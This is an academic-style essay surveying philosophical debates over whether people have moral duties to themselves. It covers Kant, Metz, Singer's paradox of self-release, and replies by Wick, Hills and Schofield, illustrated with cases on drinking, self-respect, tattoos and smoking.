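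Alison Hills defends a duty to promote one's own well-being, which a person cannot simply waive. Muñoz explains that Hills bases it on our susceptibility to pain, which we can't change at will, as Kant based his duties on our capacity for free choice. If Ana has a migraine, her pain gives Ben a reason to fetch her tablets. When Ben has a migraine, the pain is just as bad, so it would be strange if it gave him no moral reason to relieve it. Timmermann reports that Hills also thinks philosophers have rejected duties to oneself too quickly because they compare them with promises. The duty to relieve pain does not depend on an agreement, so Ben can owe it to himself without having promised himself anything.

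Such a duty gives a plausible account of the case of Nadia, whose drinking is making her ill. It is less demanding than it sounds if it resembles the duty of charity, which requires us to help people, but not on every occasion. Missing one dentist appointment would not be wrong. But if Peter is happier with the group, Hills's duty gives him a reason to stay.

It is harder to explain why the duty is owed to oneself. Timmermann thinks that Hills defends it on what appear to be consequentialist grounds, by appeal to good results. If Ben ought to relieve his migraine because pain is bad, then he ought to relieve anyone's pain for the same reason, and his own claims would count for almost nothing beside those of billions of other people. And if all that matters is reducing pain, Ben does not seem to owe anything to any particular sufferer, including himself. To defend a duty to himself, he would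 have to say that he stands in a special relation to his own life. This is plausible, since nobody else can sleep for him, but it relies on more than the badness of pain.

### Harmony, liveliness and self-cultivation

Thaddeus Metz looks for the special relation in African philosophy, although he found no African philosopher who had defended duties to oneself. According to the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, a human being becomes a person in the full sense over time, and "in direct proportion as one participates in communal life". Personhood here means something like virtue, which on this view consists entirely in how one treats others. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye added that there is in principle no limit to what a person may have to do for other people. Metz thinks that the values these philosophers apply to the community can also be applied to a single life.

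The more prominent value is harmony. When Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, explained what makes someone human, he said "I participate, I share". Metz distinguishes the two. To participate is to identify with others, which means thinking of oneself as part of a "we", taking pride in what the others achieve, and cooperating with them reliably and without force. To share is to show solidarity, which means meeting others' needs out of sympathy and for their sake. Together they amount roughly to friendliness.

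Metz's first theory, which covers both self-respect and self-care, is that we should be friendly towards ourselves by identifying with ourselves and showing solidarity with ourselves. A person who identifies with himself can depend on himself, does not undermine his own plans, and takes pride in what he has done. He fails to do this when he runs up large debts for luxuries, acts on impulse, or believes what he wishes were true. A person who shows solidarity with himself looks after his health, lets others help him, and does not torment himself with guilt out of proportion to his faults.

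Two of the twenty duties on Metz's list do not fit, and they are the two that concern Peter most. A person can be on good terms with himself and still let others humiliate or exploit him. Metz therefore suggests that the basic duty may be to respect oneself as a being who is *capable* of harmony. Such a person would not put up with contempt that he could easily avoid. On this view a person may also feel guilty when he has done wrong, even if guilt does him no good. But the change brings Metz closer to Kant, since both then hold that a person must respect the capacity that gives him dignity, which Kant takes to be reason and Metz takes to be friendliness.

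His second theory comes from the belief, common in African thought, that everything in the universe has received a vital force from God. Metz offers a secular version called liveliness, which includes health, growth, creativity, courage and confidence. On this theory we should foster liveliness in ourselves and avoid lethargy, submission and decay. Here drug addiction is wrong because it saps an addict's energy and makes him dependent, whereas on the harmony theory it is wrong because it stops him from carrying out his own plans and meeting his own needs. Metz finds it hard to say which explanation is better.

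Metz prefers harmony because liveliness allows too many exceptions. An actor who deceives himself into believing that his last performance was a triumph may put more energy into the next one than the truth would have given him. If liveliness is all that matters, he has done nothing wrong. Metz thinks there is still something wrong with the self-deception, even if the actor has better reason to continue it. The same goes for an addict with a reliable supply and a worker who benefits from being exploited. Harmony can also account for what is attractive about liveliness, since a good friend will want you to be healthy, creative and confident.

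Metz tests both theories by how well they fit the judgments of people who already believe in duties to oneself, and he says he is not trying to persuade anyone who rejects such duties. A follower of Menkiti could object that harmony matters because it joins different people who might have been enemies or strangers, and that a man alone on an island can have harmony with himself only figuratively. One could reply that people do fall out with themselves. Someone who breaks every resolution he makes, and despises himself for it, has lost something like the trust that holds a friendship together.

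Metz mentions that Confucian thinkers such as Chenyang Li also use inner harmony to explain how we should treat ourselves, although they understand harmony differently. In the Confucian tradition, self-cultivation is a lifelong effort to form one's character through study, ritual and reflection. The *Great Learning*, one of its classic texts, calls this the root of well-ordered families and states, and requires it of everyone from the emperor to the common people. But it is doubtful that a Confucian owes this effort to himself. His family and his ruler have a stake in it, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* forbids him to injure his body because he received it from his parents. Kant's rule against selling one's teeth would be easier to understand if our bodies were entrusted to us in this way, since people usually may not sell what others have entrusted to them.

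### Privacy, phones, tattoos and painful memories

Philosophers have recently applied these grounds to choices Kant could not have foreseen. Anita Allen argues that people owe it to themselves to protect their own privacy. According to Muñoz in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen thinks they should secure information about their bank accounts and genomes, and should not constantly broadcast where they are and what they believe. Allen adds that we should judge companies and governments by how well they help us protect ourselves, as well as by how much they intrude.

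Some of Allen's examples support her claim better than others. A person who publishes his genome also reveals a great deal about his sister, so he may owe his discretion to her. A man who lives alone and publicly shares his location every hour is a better test. If nobody ever takes advantage of the information, it is hard to say how he has failed in self-care. Allen could answer that he took a careless risk, like a driver who gets home safely without a seat belt. She could also say that self-respect requires him to keep some of his life private, but many people who enjoy sharing their lives publicly would disagree.

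Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argue that we have a duty to be "digital minimalists", people who decide deliberately how and how much to use their phones. They base it on a Kantian duty to protect one's own autonomy. Heavy use may also cause anxiety and lost sleep, but these would give us only prudential reasons to stop. On their argument, if a woman means to check one message and looks up an hour later, the problem is that she did not really choose to spend the hour that way. The same objection need not apply to someone who spends an hour watching videos of trains on his phone because he wants to. The duty is loose, like Kant's duty to develop one's talents, so it does not prescribe a number of hours.

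Matej Cíbik worries about fully deliberate choices whose effects last too long. He imagines Amy, who is eighteen and desperately in love with a pop star, Justin. She gets his name and image tattooed on her face, neck, shoulders and hands. Cíbik thinks she acts wrongly, because she forces her future self to go on displaying a devotion that will probably fade. He has no objection to a discreet tattoo that expresses a lasting part of someone's identity.

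Muñoz thinks Cíbik is on to something but raises two difficulties. First, people close off future options whenever they emigrate for love or leave their books to go to a party, and a life without such choices would hardly be worth living. Second, it matters why a choice limits someone's future. A Black woman who wears her natural hair to an interview may lose the job because the employer is a bigot, and we would not accuse her of wronging her future self. Some people with traditional tattoos, as in Samoan culture, may see their own case the same way. So the loss of future options is not enough to make Amy's choice wrong. Her case is special because she suffers a serious and permanent loss for something she could have expected to outgrow.

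Memories are hard to remove, but doctors have begun to weaken them. Beta-blockers can reduce the distress a memory carries, and deep brain stimulation can suppress traumatic memories. Some ethicists object that survivors have a duty to remember. Yang (2025), in *The problem of moral obligation to preserve or erase memories*, discusses a woman who hid in a closet and was the only witness to a crime. The memory torments her, but the criminal is still free and the police need her evidence.

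Yang replies that the witness can record her testimony before treatment, so the evidence no longer depends on her suffering. A drug that dulled her fear might leave her knowledge of the man's height and face intact. Other critics say that painful memories help people sympathise with fellow sufferers. Yang answers that trauma often makes people numb and withdrawn, so treatment may restore their ability to care for others.

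These replies remove an objection, but Yang also argues for treatment for the survivor's own sake. Erasing a memory may change a person in ways she cannot foresee, so she has to decide under uncertainty what she owes herself. Yang thinks she may seek treatment to honour obligations to her past, present and future selves, and concludes that treatment can be morally permissible.

The three selves may disagree, however. Her future self would like to sleep without nightmares, but her past self may have sworn, while she was hiding, that she would never forget. Kant's first command makes the choice harder if the memory is of something she did herself. Yang considers Lady Macbeth, who might want a drug to erase her memory of her crime. A duty of self-care would favour giving her the drug, but she would lose some of the knowledge of her own heart that Kant thought she owed herself above everything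 else.

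## Are duties to oneself only prudence, or duties to others in disguise?

Someone could follow most of the advice on Kant's list, or Metz's, without believing that he owes it to himself. Drinking less is usually prudent whatever its moral status, and a man with small children may owe it to them. Marcus Singer thought that every supposed duty to oneself was either only prudence or a duty to somebody else. Wick (1960), in *More About Duties to Oneself*, quotes Singer's conclusion that these are "either not genuine moral duties at all" or, if they are, "not duties to oneself".

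### An emphatic way of speaking

Singer believed that a literal duty to oneself is a contradiction, and that sensible people who talk as if they had such duties are using a figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that "you owe it to yourself" is "an emphatic way of asserting" that you have a right to do something and would be foolish not to. Similarly, on this view, a man who promises himself that he will read more is only expressing his determination to do so.

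This fits many remarks. Suppose a friend tells you after a year of hard work that you owe yourself a holiday. Kanygina (2018) explains in *What We Owe to Ourselves* that, for sceptics, this means only that you deserve one. Nobody would think you had wronged yourself if you stayed at home. Advertisers who tell us that we owe it to ourselves to try a new mattress are not making a moral claim either. A man who wants a sports car might say that he owes it to himself. Bernard Williams suspected people of using such language to make their wishes look respectable, or, in a phrase Timmermann quotes, to "launder the currency of desire".

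Other remarks are harder to read this way. Allen cites Joan Straumanis on a kind of fiction in which long-suffering women set aside their apparent duties to their families. They leave to find an education, a craft or a job, and feel they owe this to themselves. Such a woman may be insisting on her right to go, in answer to a charge of selfishness, and Singer's paraphrase allows for this. But she also seems to think that staying would be a failure on her part, and not only unwise.

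Allen asks why we should doubt that people who speak of duties to themselves mean what they say. She thinks a moral theory should explain the inconvenient things people say about morality rather than discount them. Here, it should explain why some people believe they are ethically bound in how they treat themselves, beyond any concern for their own interests.

This puts the burden of proof on Singer, but he thinks he can meet it. When a gardener says the lawn is dying for a drink, we know he is speaking figuratively because lawns don't want anything. Likewise, if Singer can show that nobody can owe himself anything, we must either read these remarks figuratively or conclude that the speakers are mistaken. So the paraphrase depends on his proof and gives us no separate reason to doubt that there are duties to oneself.

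The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody speaks, even metaphorically, of having rights against himself. If "I owe myself a holiday" is just emphasis, we might expect people to say "I have a right against myself to a holiday" for emphasis too. This objection is weaker, because figures of speech often can't be extended. We say that someone is kicking himself over a mistake, but we don't ask which foot he is using. People who take "I owe it to myself" literally also have to explain why nobody speaks of such rights, since a person we owe money normally has a right to it.

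### A profitable humiliation

We can test Singer's paraphrase on a case where the prudent choice conflicts with self-respect. A rich customer offers Owen, a waiter, a year's wages to crawl round an empty restaurant, barking, and say that he is worth no more than a dog. Owen accepts. Nobody else finds out, and the customer moves abroad. Owen pays off his debts, sleeps better than he has for years and never thinks about the evening again.

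Some of us would say that Owen owed it to himself to refuse. Singer would take us to mean that he had a right to refuse and was foolish not to. But he was not foolish, since he gained a great deal and lost almost nothing. If Singer were right about what we meant, we would take the remark back on learning how well things had turned out. Some people would, but others would reply that they had never been talking about money or sleep. Timmermann draws the same contrast when he says that looking after one's long-term interests does not make a person virtuous, and that servility may be to a person's advantage. Even Mill, who disliked talk of duties to oneself, allowed that the phrase could mean self-respect.

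A defender of the paraphrase might answer that dignity was one of Owen's interests, so he lost more than he gained. This would be plausible if he had cared about his dignity or come to regret the evening. But if the loss was important for him even though he never cared about his dignity, then "prudence" now includes respecting oneself, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word.

Our reaction to Owen might also be only distaste. Timmermann borrows Thomas Hill's example of a man who joins in when others laugh at his own deeply held convictions, and says it makes us cringe. We also cringe at bad wedding speeches, which wrong nobody. But distaste would explain only why we'd rather not watch Owen, not why some of us think he should have refused. Timmermann adds that a person shows the same qualities of character in letting himself down as in letting others down. The man who laughs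 at his own convictions is cowardly in the same way he would be if he laughed at a friend's.

Owen's case shows that some people who talk of duties to oneself mean more than Singer allows, but not that they are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes judgments of this kind as considerable but contestable, and many people would change their minds about Owen if he had needed the money for his daughter's operation. Even then, he could still have had a duty to himself, just as Ben would still owe Ana her five dollars if he needed the money for a taxi to the hospital.

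Metz (2026), in *A duty to oneself*, tests the appeal to prudence with a man who has a supply of heroin that will never run out. The man need not fear withdrawal, but Metz thinks he still owes it to himself not to spend much of his life asleep or in a pleasant haze. This is a good reply to someone who thinks prudence aims only at contentment, but prudence can aim at more. A sceptic can say the addict is imprudent because he is missing friendship, work and everything else he might have cared about. The sceptic can't point to a comparable loss in Owen's case, because Owen gave up only one evening.

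### No moral reason to help oneself

In *Too Much Morality*, Finlay (2007) makes a stronger claim than Singer's. Singer denied that we owe ourselves anything, which leaves open whether we have a weaker moral reason to look after ourselves. Finlay thinks that morality concerns only the interests of others, so nobody has any moral reason to advance his own interests as such. He may have to take care of himself to help others, but then the moral reason is their interests.

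In Finlay's main argument, a duty to myself that limited how much I should give up for others would make it wrong to give up more. He imagines someone trapped in a crowded, burning building who doesn't fight his way towards the exit, so that others can escape. We may think him foolish, but Finlay finds it absurd to call him immoral. He also gives the real case of Zell Kravinsky, who gave millions of dollars and one of his kidneys to strangers. Kravinsky's critics mainly complain that he is harming his family and friends. Finlay concludes that we call people immoral for favouring themselves too much, but not for favouring others too much, unless someone else suffers for it.

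In *Finlay's Radical Altruism*, Hull describes this morality as one of complete self-abnegation. It is certainly demanding, because Finlay thinks we morally ought to do as much as we can for others. He tells readers they are failing morally just by reading philosophy while so many people need help. But he doesn't advise them to neglect themselves. He thinks what we ought to do always depends on some goal, and there are as many kinds of "ought" as there are goals. Morality's goal is roughly that other people should not lack what is good for them. Self-interest has a different goal, and reason does not require us to put either one first. So Finlay can tell Nadia she ought to stop drinking for her own sake, though this is not a moral "ought".

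Finlay's view fits badly with Singer's paraphrase. According to Singer, if you owe yourself a holiday, there are no moral considerations against taking it. But if Finlay is right, there almost always are such considerations, because the fare could help someone who is starving. So you would hardly ever owe yourself a holiday, even in Singer's figurative sense. Finlay could avoid this problem by keeping only the second half of the paraphrase, which says it would be foolish not to go.

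One reply to the argument about sacrifice is that the man in the burning building consents to his own loss. Kanygina suggests that we assume such consent whenever someone sacrifices his own interests, which would explain why we don't condemn him. A surgeon who removes a kidney from a willing donor doesn't wrong the donor, and perhaps for the same reason Kravinsky didn't wrong himself. This reply works only if a person can release himself from a duty to himself, and Singer denied that anyone can.

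A second reply does not depend on release. In both of Finlay's examples, other people benefit from the sacrifice. Timmermann discusses a case from Jack Meiland in which a man who can't swim sees a swimmer in trouble. If he jumps in, he will drown without saving anyone. Timmermann holds that the man ought to stay ashore, not just that he may. It would be odd to admire him for jumping the way we admire the man in the fire. Finlay can still call him merely foolish, but the absurdity of condemning generosity gives us no reason to agree, because his death would help nobody. It gives us no reason in Nadia's case either, since she doesn't drink for anyone else's sake.

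### A wrong to the city

The second way of explaining away duties to oneself is at least as old as Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks whether people can treat themselves unjustly. His example is a man who kills himself in anger. The man acts voluntarily, against right reason and against the law, so he acts unjustly. But Aristotle says that he wrongs the city, not himself, because he suffers voluntarily and nobody suffers injustice voluntarily. In Book 3, Aristotle says that it is cowardly to kill oneself to escape pain. So he can criticise the character of someone who kills himself, and his conduct as a citizen, without saying that the person has wronged himself.

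The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people sometimes suffer injustice voluntarily. A householder may decide that an elaborate alarm is not worth the money, and a burglar who then breaks in still wrongs him. Aristotle could reply that the householder accepted only the risk of a burglary, whereas the man who kills himself chooses the harm itself.

His claim about the city is more doubtful, because it applies only if a city has some stake in the person's life. Kant mentioned others to whom people may owe it to stay alive, such as their spouses, children and fellow citizens, but he treated this as a separate question from what they owe themselves. A young exile whose family is dead and who belongs to no city might be in despair that would pass if he lived. If he kills himself, he wrongs no one on Kant's list, yet his death is as terrible as a citizen's. Even when a citizen dies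 this way, his loss of the rest of his life is worse than the city's loss of a citizen.

This does not prove that the exile had a duty to himself, since a great loss need not be a wrong. Even if he had such a duty, that would not entitle others to condemn him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that blame may be out of place when someone acts in desperation.

### The surgeon and the clerk

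The duty to develop our talents seems easier to explain by what we owe others. A surgeon exercises her hands for her patients, just as the nurse rests for hers. This explains why the surgeon may stop when she retires, and why a patient could complain if she stopped earlier. Singer likewise thought we owe the duties to preserve our lives and develop our talents to the people who would suffer if we neglected these duties. Allen answers that we are not just tools for other people's flourishing, because our own flourishing matters too. Singer could agree that the surgeon's flourishing matters to her and say that this gives her a prudential reason to look after her hands.

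Walter is a retired clerk with no family. His only talent was for gymnastics, and he was never good enough for anyone to pay to watch him. He spends his evenings drinking beer in front of sitcoms, which Metz lists among the things we owe it to ourselves not to do. Metz also uses gymnastics to argue against Singer's explanation, since very few gymnasts can entertain a crowd or support a family with their skill.

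Walter might still owe something to other taxpayers. Timmermann says that members of a public health service owe it to one another to stay fit, because they can't expect others to pay for illnesses that they could easily avoid. But then Walter's duty depends on how much he costs the state. If he will die early and the state will save more on his pension than it spends on his treatment, the taxpayers have no complaint about the beer. They might even object if he took up jogging and lived longer. So a duty to taxpayers can't be what people have in mind when they say that he owes himself something better.

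One could insist that everyone can help others, and that Walter could be delivering meals to his neighbours. Finlay's demanding morality would support this, but it would also count against an evening on the parallel bars, which does not help others either. If Walter's only fault is that he is not helping others, practising handstands is no better than watching another sitcom. To explain why the handstands might be a better way to treat himself, a sceptic has to go back to prudence and say that they are better for him.

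### The duties that are left

The sceptic can use different explanations for different duties, because each duty needs only one. Prudence explains well why we should look after our health, avoid large debts for luxuries, stop overworking and leave an abusive partner. Duties to others explain why a surgeon should exercise her hands and why parents should not take reckless risks. They also explain part of why a worker should challenge exploitation, since doing so may protect the next worker.

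Prudence is an especially good rival explanation for duties of self-care, because these duties require us to do what is good for us. If neglecting my teeth became better for me, I would have neither a prudential reason nor a duty of self-care to look after them. So no case like Owen's can show one without the other. Believers in duties to oneself and sceptics will agree about when I should go to the dentist, but disagree about what kind of fault it is not to go.

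People who believe in duties to oneself can appeal to how people feel about such faults. Metz mentions a student who feels guilty about not finishing a dissertation in which no one else has a stake, and he takes this kind of guilt as a strong sign that people are doing themselves an injustice. The guilt is some evidence, but people also feel guilty for surviving accidents in which others died, though they have wronged nobody.

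Duties of self-respect, such as the duty not to hate oneself, are harder to explain away. Metz's sceptic says that self-hatred is hardly a source of joy, which is usually true. But a runner's contempt for herself might drive her to train, and she might win medals, enjoy them, and be kind to everyone else. Her self-hatred would then be neither imprudent nor harmful to anyone else. Yet if she felt the same contempt for a blameless neighbour, we would think her unfair to him, even if he never found out and somehow benefited from it. By the same reasoning, she seems to be unfair to herself.

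A sceptic could resist this conclusion by saying that the runner fails in a duty she owes to no one, as Dworkin says of our responsibility to live well. Or he could say that she does nothing wrong, and that anyone who thinks she wrongs herself is mistaken. If Singer's critics do not accept his paraphrase, Singer would have to give the second reply, and he would then need his proof that nobody can owe himself anything.

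## Is the idea of a duty to oneself a contradiction?

Singer set out his proof in "On Duties to Oneself", a four-page paper published in 1959. It has three premises:

1. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone who has a right against you can give it up, and so release you from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

Ben's debt to Ana fits all three. She has a right to her five dollars and can waive that right, but Ben can't release himself from the debt.

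Suppose that Nadia has a duty to herself to stop drinking. A duty to someone gives that person a right, so Nadia has a right against herself that she stop. People can give up their rights, so she can release herself from the duty. But nobody can release himself from a duty. Nadia therefore both can and cannot release herself, which is a contradiction, so we have to give up the supposition. The same reasoning applies to any duty that anyone might owe himself, because it uses no facts specific to Nadia or drinking.

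Singer thought it "essential to the nature of an obligation" that a person can't escape one by not wanting to perform it or by deciding not to. This is easy to accept, since a diet that let you eat whatever you decided to eat would not be a diet. If Nadia can cancel her duty each time she wants a drink, it is hard to see how the duty ever constrains her drinking.

Singer's point is stronger than the familiar one that some wrongs take two people. Nobody can steal his own lunch money or trick himself with a promise he knows to be false, a limit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "asymmetry of possibilities". But a person can break his own leg or crawl round a restaurant barking, and if Singer is right, he cannot wrong himself even by doing these things.

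The argument doesn't count against the nurse's duty to rest, which she owes to her patients, or Dworkin's responsibility to live well, which we owe to no one. But anyone who thinks that Nadia wrongs herself has to reject a premise. In *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, Muñoz recommends combining the first two premises into one claim, that a person to whom you owe a duty can release you from it. Some philosophers define having a right as being owed a duty, while others define a right as something its holder can waive, so a dispute about which of the two premises is false may be only a dispute about the word "right".

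### The sovereign and his own laws

The core of Singer's argument was three centuries old, though he did not mention this. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state. If a king bans hunting in a forest and then wants to hunt there, he can simply repeal the ban. Hobbes concluded that the ban had never applied to the king, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". He thought that nobody can be bound to himself, since anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. Singer applied similar reasoning to morality.

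Rousseau accepted a legal maxim that nobody is bound by commitments he makes to himself. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* point out, he argued that a citizen can still owe duties to the sovereign. For Rousseau the sovereign is the whole people, and a citizen's commitment to a body he belongs to is not simply a commitment to himself.

Kant raised the problem against his own view in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. He says that whoever imposes an obligation could always release the person under it. If both are the same person, that person would not be bound at all. So if "I" has the same sense in "I bind" and "I am bound", then "a duty to oneself is a self-contradictory concept".

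Kant answers that we can consider a human being in two senses: as a creature of the natural world, with appetites and enough reason to satisfy them, and as a free person who can recognise the moral law and act on it. On a common reading, the free person imposes the duty and the creature with appetites has to obey. On this reading, Nadia's craving doesn't release her from the duty, because she imposed it on herself as a free person.

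But if Nadia's reason bound her, why may it not release her? Kant would say that reason does not make the moral law by decree and so cannot repeal it. That may be true, but then the duty survives because nobody can repeal it, and the distinction between two senses of "I" adds little. The distinction also makes it unclear whether Nadia owes anything to herself, if one aspect of her binds another. Kant's interpreters disagree about whether he needs two selves, and Muñoz thinks that those who settle for duties between parts of a person have conceded most of what Singer wanted.

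### How the subject disappeared and returned

Several philosophers replied to Singer within two or three years, and he defended his argument in 1963. After that philosophers discussed the topic less, although Hill and a few others went on writing about self-respect. In 2015 Michael Cholbi wrote that duties to oneself had "largely disappeared from the radar of academic philosophers".

Singer's four-page paper probably wasn't the only reason philosophers neglected duties to oneself. Those who already held the narrow view had little reason to look for such duties, and his argument discouraged them further. It also meant that people who might have asked what we owe ourselves now had to ask whether the idea made sense. Muñoz adds that Singer's critics were scattered across separate literatures, and that most attacked one premise without developing a theory of their own.

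Philosophers returned to the subject slowly. Alison Hills published a defence of duties to oneself in 2003, and Timmermann published his in 2006. In the same year, Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* presented morality in terms of demands that people can address to one another, an idea Paul Schofield later used to develop a new theory of duties to oneself. In his book *Duty to Self* (2021), Schofield took the absence of an entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as a sign of neglect. An entry by Muñoz (2022) appeared the following January.

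In January 2025 the philosophy journal The Monist devoted an issue to "What We Owe to Ourselves", with Yuliya Kanygina, Janis David Schaab and Muñoz as advisory editors. The journal describes it as the first special issue on the topic in decades, and says that most Western philosophers of the twentieth century thought duties to oneself "quaint at best, nonsense at worst". The issue includes Metz's theories of harmony and liveliness and Kanygina's argument that the burden of proof falls on those who would leave the agent out of morality.

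Some of these writers now argue that people can release themselves from a duty, and that a duty can bind someone who is free to cancel it. For most of the period since 1959, however, Singer's opponents agreed with him that self-release is impossible, and tried to show that a person might still have duties to himself.

### Duties that nobody can cancel

Daniel Kading, one of Singer's first critics, pointed out that the person who could release you from a duty may not be available. Suppose Ana, on her deathbed, makes Ben promise to bury her beside her sister. Once she is dead she cannot release him, but he is still bound. So it seems a person can owe a duty to someone who has no power to cancel it.

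Singer replied that we would not say that Ana has a right after her death, that somebody else might have the power to release Ben, and that she could have released him while she was alive. He also explained that his premise requires only that we can speak of her releasing him without contradiction, not that she keeps the power in all circumstances. Muñoz asks why the dead can't have rights, but he thinks Kading's example fails for a different reason. Ben has outlived Ana, so he can break his promise when she is no longer there to release him. Nadia cannot outlive herself, so whenever she is there to break a duty to herself, the person who could release her is there too.

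Warner Wick went much further and held that nobody can release anyone from a duty. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that Ana's "My treat" changes nothing, and that a dentist still has a duty to leave a patient's teeth alone after the patient signs a consent form.

Wick also offered a better reply, now the most popular one. It goes back to Kant's distinction between legal-type duties, which he called juridical, and other duties. A legal-type duty concerns what a person does, not why he does it. Others may demand that he comply and may force him to, and the person he owes the duty to can let him off. Ben's debt and the duty of Timmermann's shopkeeper to give the right change are both examples.

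Non-legal duties require a person to act well and for the right reasons. Nobody can force anyone to have the right reasons, since a threat would only supply another motive. Nobody can release anyone from these duties either, because if we ought to care about our neighbours because they matter, they can't change that by deciding not to matter. Wick replies that Singer's argument works for legal-type duties, but that duties to oneself are non-legal. Peter can forgive a debt that the men at the club owe him, but he can't make his own dignity unimportant just because he wants company for an evening.

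Kading similarly distinguished between obligations that arise from agreements and obligations that arise because we can affect someone's interests. He accepted that nobody can have the first kind to himself, but thought that we are obliged to do as much good as we can, even if that only means making ourselves happy. Hills also rejects the legal model, and bases her duty of self-care on our susceptibility to pain.

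One objection is that Wick's duties to oneself are not really duties. Muñoz argues that duties differ from ordinary good reasons because people may enforce them. If Ben has a duty not to hit Ana, she may stop his arm, but nobody may force him to floss. On this view, Wick's duties are closer to moral advice. The philosopher Mary Mothersill made a similar complaint at the time, saying that for Wick duties to oneself had to be "of a completely different order from duties of the familiar sort". Singer could accept such duties and reply that he was writing about the familiar sort.

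This objection relies too heavily on enforcement. Suppose a neighbour nurses Ben through pneumonia and he never thanks her. She cannot sue him, and it would be absurd to extract his gratitude by force, but most of us would say he owed it to her. It is harder to explain why a non-legal duty should be one that Nadia owes *to herself*. She cannot waive it, and it is doubtful that she can demand its fulfilment from herself, so she has none of the control that defines being owed something on standing theories. An interest theorist can say that she owes it to herself because her own good is at stake. The popular reply therefore works well for those who hold an interest theory of owing a duty, and much less well for anyone else.

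Hills has another argument that does not require a special type of duty. Many people believe that some rights are inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot give them up. If Ana signed a contract making herself Ben's slave, he would still have a duty not to own her. And if some duties to others survive their consent, it's not surprising that some duties to ourselves survive our own. Connie Rosati suggests that this is because our rights depend on the value of persons, which nobody can consistently disregard, even in their own case.

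This directly answers Singer, because it treats the two cases alike and denies his claim that people can always give up their rights. Muñoz finds the idea plausible. He thinks you would wrong him by killing or torturing him for fun even if he agreed to it, although he admits he has no theory of why. But the argument covers only a few duties. It may explain why someone must not sell himself into slavery, but not why Walter should turn off the television, since Walter could certainly give a friend permission to waste his evening.

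### Owing something to a later self

Schofield wants an explanation that applies more widely. According to Darwall, I have a duty to you when you could legitimately demand something of me, and you address such a demand from your point of view to mine. Schofield argues that this requires two points of view but not two people. He uses "perspective" for a standpoint from which someone perceives, feels, judges and decides, with the interests they have at the time. One person occupies many perspectives over a lifetime, and these can conflict.

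Schofield's main example is a smoker, whom Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, calls Alan. Alan enjoys smoking now and has no symptoms, but in twenty years it will make him ill. From that later perspective he could legitimately demand that he smoke less now, just as a colleague could if his smoke were making her ill. So he has a duty to stop, which he owes to himself because he is the one who will be ill.

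Alan can't release himself from this duty today. Only someone who occupies the perspective from which a demand comes can waive it, and Alan does not yet occupy the perspective of the man with the bad lungs. Feeling sure that he will forgive himself is not enough, just as knowing that you would let me into your house doesn't entitle me to walk in without asking. Schofield thinks the same reasoning forbids people to tie their own hands unfairly. A young socialist who makes it impossible for himself to give money to conservative causes in later life treats his older self as an opponent.

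Schofield's theory has a clear advantage over Timmermann's reading of Kant because it identifies someone the smoker has wronged, whereas Timmermann's reading made him look merely inconsistent or imprudent. It also explains why "it's my body" is a weak excuse for smoking, since it will still be Alan's body in twenty years, when he may want to use it for something else.

Yuliya Kanygina, in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021), objects that our choices affect which later perspectives exist. She adapts a puzzle from Derek Parfit. If a wasteful policy changes who meets whom, people born a century later into a poorer world cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Kanygina imagines Bob, who decides at fifteen not to exercise. At sixty he is mildly overweight, has minor health problems and can't go hiking with his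 friends. He complains from a perspective that exists only because of the decision he complains about. If he had exercised, there would instead have been the perspective of a fit man of sixty, watching the sunset from a mountain.

One might answer that Bob wants to be fit at sixty either way, so the decision harms an interest that doesn't depend on it. Schaab replies with a case in which the interest does depend on the choice. He can work on a paper or play video games. If he plays, he will miss the deadline and regret it two months later. If he works, he will grow tired of the paper and stop caring about the deadline. So if he had worked, he would never have had the perspective from which he regrets playing.

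Schofield could also say that whichever sixty-year-old Bob becomes may demand that his younger self take care of his health. Kanygina thinks that this makes the demand redundant. If we know what Bob owes himself because he is a person who deserves respect, then that respect explains the duty, and the imagined complaint from the future adds nothing. The most natural reply is that the person wronged is Bob himself, who exists either way and would have been better off if he had exercised. But Bob also exists at fifteen. If the duty is to him and not to one of his perspectives, Schofield has lost his reason for thinking that Bob can't release himself from it at that age.

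Surgery creates a different problem. Suppose an operation would cause you 100 units of pain today, but without it you would suffer 600 units over the rest of your life. It seems obvious that you may have the operation, and it is probably sensible to do so. But Schofield thinks we should not simply add up gains and losses across a life, any more than we should across different people. Kanygina divides the rest of the life into ten perspectives with 60 units of pain each. If we compare these with today's perspective one at a time, you always have a stronger complaint today, with 100 units. The operation then looks like a heroic sacrifice for ten strangers, which is at most supererogatory.

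On Schofield's theory, it looks wrong to schedule an operation for next month, because you would be arranging pain for a later self who has not agreed to it. Muñoz makes this objection using the example of having his wisdom teeth out, which means some hours of grogginess and discomfort but will spare him more pain later. He seems unable to consent, because he does not yet occupy the perspective of the man in the chair. If perspectives last only a moment, he can't consent even to what will happen in thirty seconds, and his dentist can never get valid permission from him.

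Schofield answers that his theory doesn't say how demanding these duties are, so perhaps people may harm their later selves more than they may harm others. Schaab replies that Schofield would have to allow far more harm. We usually think it wrong to force one person through an operation to spare ten others smaller pains, even if the smaller pains add up to more. If I may put myself through an operation next month to spare myself smaller pains at other times, then my relation to my later self is not much like my relation to another person, and Schofield's theory depends on the two being alike.

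Schaab also doubts that anyone could ever use the power of release that Schofield describes. Suppose that Alan, at fifty, says that he enjoyed every cigarette and holds nothing against himself. He now has the right perspective to release his younger self from the duty, but at thirty he smoked without actual consent, and his forgiveness at fifty does not change that. It is as if Ana told Ben that he need not pay after he had already wronged her by refusing. Duties to a past self have the opposite problem, because the past self would have had to waive the duty before anyone was bound by it.

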